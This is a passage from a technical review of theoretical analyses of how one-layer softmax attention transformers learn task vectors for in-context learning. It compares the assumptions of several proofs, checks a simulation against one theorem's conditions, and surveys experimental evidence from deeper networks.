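
This calculation doesn't show what $W_V$ would learn from such data, but it suggests that the theorem's constant error may come from having two opposite items and may not carry over to ordinary lists of countries and capitals. Bu and colleagues report simulations only with two items per task, so it would be useful to test more.

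### The task word in training sentences

Training on questions carries over to bare pairs because the word "capital" has the same vector $a_k$ that "Tokyo" and "Paris" have in common.

If "capital" had a different vector $c$, the network could still learn to answer questions by mapping $c$ to $a_k$. But a list of bare pairs contains $a_k$, not $c$. If $c$ and $a_k$ have a cosine of $\rho$ and training has turned $W_Vc$ fully towards $a_k$, the transformed $a_k$ has a cosine of only about $\rho$ with the right direction. For "Beijing" to score higher than "China" with evenly spread attention, $\rho$ must be above about 0.37 if the item features in the demonstrations cancel, and above about 0.78 if they all have the same sign.

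Bu and colleagues admit that the task vector measured for capitals doesn't exactly match the vector for the word "Capital", but they don't say how far apart the two are, so it's unclear whether the match is close enough for this argument. Ordinary text also often doesn't name the relation, as in "Tokyo, Japan", and the proof has no training signal for such sentences.

### One-token answers from a fixed dictionary

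The network produces a single token, and both the training loss and the 0-1 loss score only that token. Bu and colleagues list this as a limitation and note that real factual retrieval often requires several tokens. After "Ethiopia", for example, a model may have to produce "Addis" and then "Ababa". When it predicts the second word, the last token is "Addis", so the residual connection supplies the vector for "Addis" instead of the one for "Ethiopia". Adding the "capital of" vector again wouldn't give "Ababa". The model would need to have stored how the name continues, or to carry information forward from the query.

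Because the dictionary is fixed and noiseless, the right answer's vector stays the same throughout training and the final scores are easy to bound. Entries with several meanings would complicate the analysis.

In a task where the query "Apple" has the answer "Fruit", the word "Fruit" might also mean "outcome". If the two meanings are equally strong, its dictionary entry before scaling is $a_1+b_1+a_2+b_2$, which has length 2. If "Apple" has only its species meaning, a perfect task vector gives the output $1.1a_1+b_1$. "Fruit" then scores 1.05, below the 1.10 for "Apple". This happens because entries are scaled to length 1, which leaves a word with two meanings only part of that length for each. Bu and colleagues say the analysis could include such entries but would need further assumptions about how a word's meanings relate to its answers.

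In a real model, the word vectors also change during training. Bu and colleagues suspect that better word vectors and better retrieval reinforce each other. Nichani and colleagues and Vural and colleagues also fix their word vectors, so none of these proofs explains how "Japan" and "Tokyo" come to share a feature.

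## Assumptions about the network and its training

The three analyses all study one layer of softmax attention with a single head. They differ in almost everything around it.

| | Li and colleagues, 2024 | Bu and colleagues, 2024 | Bu and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Softmax over the demonstrations, without the query | Softmax over the demonstrations, without the query | Softmax over all earlier tokens, without the query |
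| Feed-forward layer | ReLU | ReLU | None; a linear value matrix takes its place |
| Residual stream | None | None | Adds the query to the attention output |
| Normalization | None | None | Divides the attention output by its length |
| Loss | Hinge | Cross-entropy plus a penalty on large weights | Cross-entropy |
| Input format | Each input stacked on its label | Each word stacked on its label | Words and answers as separate tokens |
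| Starting weights | Multiples of the identity for queries, keys and values; Gaussian neurons | Multiples of the identity for queries and keys; Gaussian neurons | Gaussian for queries, keys and values |
| Trained | Query, key and value matrices; neurons | The word parts of the query and key matrices; neurons | Query, key and value matrices |
| Frozen | The sign of each neuron's vote | The value matrix and the sign of each neuron's vote | The output matrix |

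### The output matrix and the missing ReLU

In the 2025 network, an output matrix follows the normalization step. Bu and colleagues fix this matrix at the identity, so a clean task vector stays at length 1, which is within the range where the right answer ranks first.

Suppose instead that the output matrix were $s$ times the identity and that training could change $s$. With a perfect task vector and the 114 dictionary entries of the simulation, the cross-entropy loss is lowest at $s\approx5.5$. The probability of "Beijing" is then 21%, up from 3.6% at $s=1$, but that of "capital" is 53%, so training would lower the loss and make the top-ranked answer wrong. This happens because a longer task vector raises the score of "Beijing" relative to the 107 entries unrelated to the task, but raises the score of "capital" even more.

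A language model can avoid this problem. GPT-2 normalizes the whole residual stream just before its output layer, and learned weights can then scale up the task vector and the query together, which leaves their ranking unchanged. But GPT-2 normalizes the input of each attention layer, not the output, so the length of the vector that a layer adds isn't fixed.

The network also has no ReLU, because what Bu and colleagues call its MLP (feed-forward layer) is the value matrix $W_V$. This makes the gradient much simpler. In the 2024 proof by Li and colleagues, the ReLU requires at least order $M_1^2\log M_1$ neurons, where $M_1$ is the number of patterns. For 100 patterns, that is about 46,000 neurons if the constant factor is 1.

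Leaving out the ReLU matters most for the theorem about failure. If a linear matrix passes on an item feature, it does so in proportion to the feature's strength. A ReLU layer with suitable thresholds could drop a weak item feature and keep a strong task concept, which might remove some of the contamination that demonstration training causes. The theorem doesn't rule this out. The vector that Merullo and colleagues extracted from GPT-2 also came from feed-forward layers, so the proof explains it only by analogy.

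### Keeping the query out of the average

All three networks use the query to choose where to attend, but the query can't attend to itself. In GPT-2 it can.

For the 2025 result, this exclusion does a lot of work. Question-answer training gives a clean task vector because the words that pass through $W_V$ contain no item features. If the query joined them and attention were spread evenly over the $M+1$ words, the average would contain

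$$\frac{1}{M+1}\big(1.1\,a_k+y\,b_k\big)$$

plus common words. The answer contains $a_k+y\,b_k$ with the same sign $y$ in every sentence. The link in $W_V$ from $b_k$ to itself would therefore grow about 90% as fast as the link from $a_k$ to itself, and it would do so in a sample of any size. On a list of demonstrations, $W_V$ would then pass on the item features of Japan and France. The network could avoid this only if attention learned early to ignore the query.

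Wu and Cao (2026), in *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction*, prove that a one-layer transformer can learn to label a query point by a majority vote of the $K$ nearest points in the prompt. The network retrieves one neighbour per step, and a residual connection keeps the query and adds up the labels found so far. Wu and Cao freeze the value matrix, merge the query and key matrices into one matrix $W$, and initialize $W$ at zero.

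The data are so symmetric that $W$ depends on only two numbers throughout training, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. All points lie on a sphere of radius 1. A point $x_i$ gets the score $\alpha\,x_i^\top x_{\text{query}}$, and the query gives itself the score $\alpha+\beta$. Let $p_0$ be the share of attention on the query and $p_i$ the share on point $i$, with point 1 the nearest. The expected loss is

$$\mathbb E\Big[(1-p_1)^2+\sum_{i\ge2}p_i^2+\tfrac12p_0^2\Big].$$

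At the start every score is zero, so the query gets the same attention as any point. Wu and Cao prove that $\alpha$ then grows without limit, $\beta$ falls without limit, and $\beta/\alpha$ tends to $-2$. The ratio makes sense because even the nearest point can lie almost opposite the query and score close to $-\alpha$, so the query's own score has to fall to about $-\alpha$ to avoid drawing attention away from that point.

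The 2025 network probably wouldn't learn to ignore the query in the same way. Attention to the query only raises the loss in the nearest-neighbour task, but in the question-answer sentences it would supply more of the right item feature, which would lower the cross-entropy loss.

### Starting weights and step sizes

The conditions of the 2025 theorem require all starting weights to be small. For $W_V$ this hardly restricts anything, because normalization removes its scale. For any $c>0$,

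$$L(c\,W_V)=L(W_V),\qquad \nabla L(c\,W_V)=\tfrac1c\,\nabla L(W_V).$$

Multiplying the starting scale $\sigma_1$ by $c$ and the step factor $q_V$ by $c^2$ changes only the size of $W_V$ during a run, so only the ratio $q_V/\sigma_1^2$ affects what the network learns. Because the query and key matrices start small, attention begins almost uniform. In the simulation, the initial scores are around 0.00005, and they would still be only about 0.02 with weights of the more usual size $1/\sqrt d$.

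The step sizes are further from common practice. In the simulation, the step size for the query and key matrices is 5, which is 100,000 times the one for $W_V$. If $W_V$ also had a step size of 5, the first step would change $w_k$, the strength of the task link, by about 1.1. This is four times the initial length of the vector $W_Va_k$, and the proof's description of slow, steady growth would no longer apply. None of the three analyses covers Adam, which is usually used to train language models and adapts the step for each weight to the recent size of its gradients.

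Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, give a reason to expect such unequal steps. Their one-layer network has to decide whether a string contains a particular symbol. It has one attention score $\alpha_i$ and one output weight $\beta_i$ for each of $d$ symbols, and its output is $f=\sum_i\gamma_i\beta_i-1$, where $\gamma_i$ is the attention on symbol $i$. A change in a score has the effect

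$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial\alpha_i}=\gamma_i\Big(\beta_i-\sum_j\gamma_j\beta_j\Big).$$

If all output weights are equal, this is zero for every symbol, and attention gets no training signal. Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that if training starts from even attention and takes one gradient step on attention first, it fails for at least one target symbol, however long the output weights are trained afterward. Training succeeds for every symbol if it takes one step on the output weights, then one on attention, then further steps on the output weights. The attention step has to be very large. With 50 symbols, an output step size of 20 and a target loss of 0.01, their theorem requires an attention step size above 25,000.

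The experiments also compared training orders, with 50 random starts for each. In the bigram task, the network predicts the next token from what followed the current token earlier in the prompt. In the AND task, a string must contain two target symbols, and the network uses four attention heads and several attention steps instead of one.

| Training order | Accuracy, one symbol | Accuracy, bigram | Accuracy, AND |
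|---|---|---|---|
| Both together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Attention only | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.94 |
| Output only | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Attention, then output | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Output, attention, output | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

When both parts were trained together on the one-symbol task, attention barely changed for the first 30 steps and was nearly saturated by step 127. The AND task is the exception. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that with four heads, some random output weights already favour a target symbol, which gives attention a training signal from the start.

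The 2025 proof has the same order built into its equations, since attention moves towards the task word only once $w_k$ is positive.

### The simulation against the conditions

The table extends the earlier check of the simulation's $d$ and $q_V$ to the other conditions of the 2025 theorem, again with the generous value $C=1$ and failure probability $\delta=0.1$.

| Quantity | Condition | Simulation | Met |
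|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension $d$ | At least 26,000 | 3,000 | No |
| Tasks $K$ | At least 2.3 | 2 | No |
| Common words $K'$ | At least 30 | 100 | Yes |
| Training sentences $N$ | At least 16 | 200 | Yes |
| Noise $\sigma_p$ | At most 0.018 | 0.010 | Yes |
| Starting scale $\sigma_0$ | At most 0.018 | 0.001 | Yes |
| Starting scale $\sigma_1$ | At most 0.011 | 0.005 | Yes |
| Step size $\eta$ | At most 260 | 5 | Yes |
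| Step factor $q_V$ | At least 0.0098 | 0.00001 | No |

Raising $q_V$ to its minimum would lower the limit on $\eta$ to about 0.9, so the simulation would then break that condition instead.

The number of tasks, $K$, must be at least $C\log(1/\delta)$. With two tasks and $C=1$, $\delta$ can't be below 0.135, so the theorem would hold with a probability of at most 86%. With $C=10$, the probability would be at most 18%. When there are only two tasks, each word relates to the other task with probability $1/K$, or one half. The prompts are therefore noisier than those the theory is meant for, though the network still learns them.

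These conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary, so success outside them suggests that the result holds more broadly than the proof shows. But a single setting with two tasks and 30 positions is not enough to confirm how training time grows with the number of tasks or the length of the sentence.

The condition on the dimension would be the hardest to meet in practice. Apart from constants, $d\ge CM^2\log(\cdot)$ requires the chance overlap between two random vectors, about $\sqrt{\log(\cdot)/d}$, to be smaller than $1/M$, the task word's share of attention at the start of training. With the simulation's other settings and $C=1$, GPT-J's 4,096 dimensions would allow at most 12 words before the query. A passage of 1,000 words would need roughly 40 million dimensions.

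Softmax attention doesn't seem to inherently need this kind of requirement. The strings that Han and Ghoshdastidar study have no maximum length, and their average length is $d-1$, far more than the square root of $d$. But their setting is much more idealized. The vectors for the symbols are exactly perpendicular and have no noise, the weights start at zero, and the main theorem uses the exact average loss instead of a sample.

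### What the 2024 networks have built in

The 2024 simulation by Bu and colleagues shows how strongly an identity initialization favours similar inputs. The word vectors have length 10, the two word vectors of a task have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and the initial scale is 0.1. A demonstration with the same sign as the query therefore gets an attention score of 1, and one with the opposite sign gets 0.5. If two of the four demonstrations match the query's sign, they together receive 62% of the attention before training begins.

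This head start matters because the demonstrations are chosen independently of the query's label. If attention were even, the average label in the prompt would carry no information about the right answer, so the neurons would on average get no signal for distinguishing the labels. Attention, in turn, gets no signal from neurons that respond equally to both labels. Starting from the identity gives attention an initial bias in the right direction, whereas a random start would leave only a small accidental bias that could point either way.

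The 2024 proof by Bu and colleagues, in which the 0-1 loss falls exponentially, depends on this initial preference. The proof measures it by $w^*$, which is zero when the starting scale of the query and key matrices is zero. The neurons' starting scale may be at most proportional to $w^{*2}$, so it cannot be positive when $w^*$ is zero.

Starting from the identity also keeps the expected query and key matrices as sums of separate terms, one for each direction $a_k$ and $b_k$, so the proof can track a few numbers instead of whole matrices.

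In that network, only the word parts of the query and key matrices are trained, and the fixed value matrix passes on only labels. The network therefore can't send item features from the words to the output, as the 2025 network mistakenly does after demonstration training. Li and colleagues train the value matrix, so they have to prove that the neurons come to depend on the labels.

Stacking each input on its label lets the network skip another step. In a real prompt, "Japan" and "Tokyo" occupy different positions, and a network has to connect them before it can look up one and retrieve the other. In their bigram task, Han and Ghoshdastidar handle this step explicitly with an extra attention layer, fixed by hand so that each position already carries the token before it.

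Recent work keeps many of these simplifications. Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, study softmax attention on linear regression with stacked columns, a frozen value matrix, merged query and key matrices, and no attention from the query to itself. In return they get an exact formula for the error on new inputs. If the $K$ training features are perpendicular vectors $v_1,\dots,v_K$ of length 1, the formula corresponds to attention scores from the matrix

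$$Q\;\propto\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}v_kv_k^\top-\bar v\,\bar v^\top,\qquad \bar v=\frac{1}{\sqrt K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}v_k .$$

Training has raised the score of each feature with itself and slightly lowered its score with every other feature. For a new feature equal to $\bar v$, which is made entirely of the old ones in equal parts, the small negative scores add up to cancel the positive part exactly. Attention is then spread evenly, and the network does no better than guessing.

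The theorem of Li and colleagues on new patterns allows the same equal mixture and guarantees a small error. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because they concern different tasks and different starting weights. But Li and colleagues' proof bounds each link between different patterns separately, at order $1/M_1$ up to logarithmic factors, and a mixture of all $M_1$ patterns adds up about $M_1$ such links for each pattern. Their experiments on new patterns used only six old patterns, so mixtures of many are worth testing.

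### Proofs for more than one attention layer

*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) notes that theory has concentrated on a single layer of linear attention. A few training proofs cover deeper networks, and most of these are about induction heads, which are circuits of two attention layers. The earlier layer adds to each token a record of the one before it. The later layer uses these records to find where the current token occurred before and copy what followed.

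Wu and Cao cite a 2024 proof by Nichani, Damian and Lee that gradient descent can produce a generalized induction head. They also cite an analysis by Chen and colleagues of a modified two-layer transformer on sequences in which each token depends on several earlier ones. Han and Ghoshdastidar cite work by Bietti and colleagues, who train the output matrix before the key matrices of the two attention layers. Han and Ghoshdastidar note that, in their proofs, Bietti's and Chen's groups use inputs of fixed length and train the parts of the network in separate stages.

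Other proofs cover deeper transformers by reusing a layer or by training only one. Wu and Cao cite a 2026 result on a looped transformer, which applies the same linear attention layer repeatedly with layer normalization. This transformer learns the power method, a standard way to find the main direction of variation in data. *Unlabeled Data Can Provably Enhance In-Context Learning of Transformers* (2026) proves that gradient descent brings a matrix in a transformer's first attention layer close to its ideal value, with the squared distance shrinking by a constant factor per step. The proof uses teacher forcing, in which the network receives the correct intermediate results during training instead of its own.

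None of these networks forms a task vector and adds it to a query. For that, the evidence from deeper models comes from experiments.

### Task vectors in deeper networks

In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models from scratch. The main model had three layers, four heads and 64 dimensions. It was trained on 76.8 million prompts, each with up to 63 examples of a linear function of six variables. The mean squared error was about 0.25 with an injected task vector and no examples, somewhat lower with the examples in place, and about 1.2 for random predictions.

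The vector took more than one layer to form. When Yang and colleagues plotted the activations for three functions, separate clusters began to appear only after the second layer, and they still overlapped. In that layer, each output position attended to itself and to the previous output, so the model could update its estimate of the task from one example to the next. Each new input attended mainly to the output just before it, where the model had stored the estimate. The 2025 network, by contrast, averages over the whole prompt in a single step.

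Yang and colleagues varied the number of layers from three to eight and the number of variables from four to nine. The task vectors were strongest with three to five layers and at most seven variables, and they became less distinct in deeper models. Yang and colleagues suggest that a deeper model spreads information about the task over several layers, or computes the answer directly without relying on a stored estimate. The vector was clearest around the prompt length where further examples stopped lowering the error, and it dispersed in longer prompts.

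The prompt format also mattered. Yang and colleagues found no sign of a task vector in their models when an extra token separated each input from its output, like the arrow in the prompts of Hendel and colleagues. The dependence on format and depth makes it hard to accept without qualification that task vectors are a general property of attention-based networks. Dong and colleagues suggest this because task vectors appear in small transformers trained from scratch. Ordinary training produced only weak vectors. To get a strong one at a chosen layer, Yang and colleagues had to add a loss term that rewards good predictions from the injected vector.

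Han, Song and colleagues (2024) studied when task vectors form in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*. They trained a 12-layer transformer with 128 dimensions on four regression tasks. Each input had 16 numbers, but only four mattered, a different four for each task. A model that recognizes the task can ignore the other twelve and needs far fewer examples.

At first, the activations for all four tasks were clustered together, and the model behaved as if any of the 16 numbers could matter. Around epoch 10, the activations for one task separated from the rest, and the model's error on that task dropped sharply. The other three separated around epoch 40, when their errors dropped too. The separation was visible only from the fifth layer onwards.

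To check that the model used these clusters, Han and colleagues replaced the activations at layer 5 with the average for another task. While three of the tasks still shared a cluster, swapping their averages did little or no harm, but swapping between clusters sharply raised the error. By the end of training, swapping between any two tasks sharply raised the error. The model had learned to recognize the tasks at about the same time as it learned to apply a different procedure to each.

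In the 2025 network, gradient descent only has to learn the task vector. The residual connection and the fixed dictionary already turn the direction $a_k$ into the right answer before training starts, so the task vector has a fixed target. A deeper network has to learn the vector and the layers that read it together, and each is of little use without the other. The same kind of dependence delays the learning of attention in Han and Ghoshdastidar's one-layer experiments, but a deeper network has many more parts that depend on each other.

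When Han and colleagues let the relevant numbers overlap between tasks, the overlapping tasks were still partly mixed at the end of training and had the same error throughout. In a mixture of linear, sparse linear, leaky ReLU and quadratic regression, the model learned every type except quadratic, but it did not form distinct clusters. Deleting attention heads one at a time indicated that the model used the same heads for the three types it learned. A network seems to form separate task vectors when the tasks require different computations, whereas in the theory every task has its own direction from the outset.

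Han and colleagues found a similar link in pretrained Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 and OLMo models with 2 to 70 billion weights. The easier it was to read the task from a model's intermediate activations, the better the model did the task. The twelve tasks included finding the first noun in a sentence and applying a hidden logical operation to two binary numbers. Fine-tuning the earlier layers improved both readability and performance more than fine-tuning the later ones, so in these models much of the difficulty lies in the earlier layers, which identify the task.
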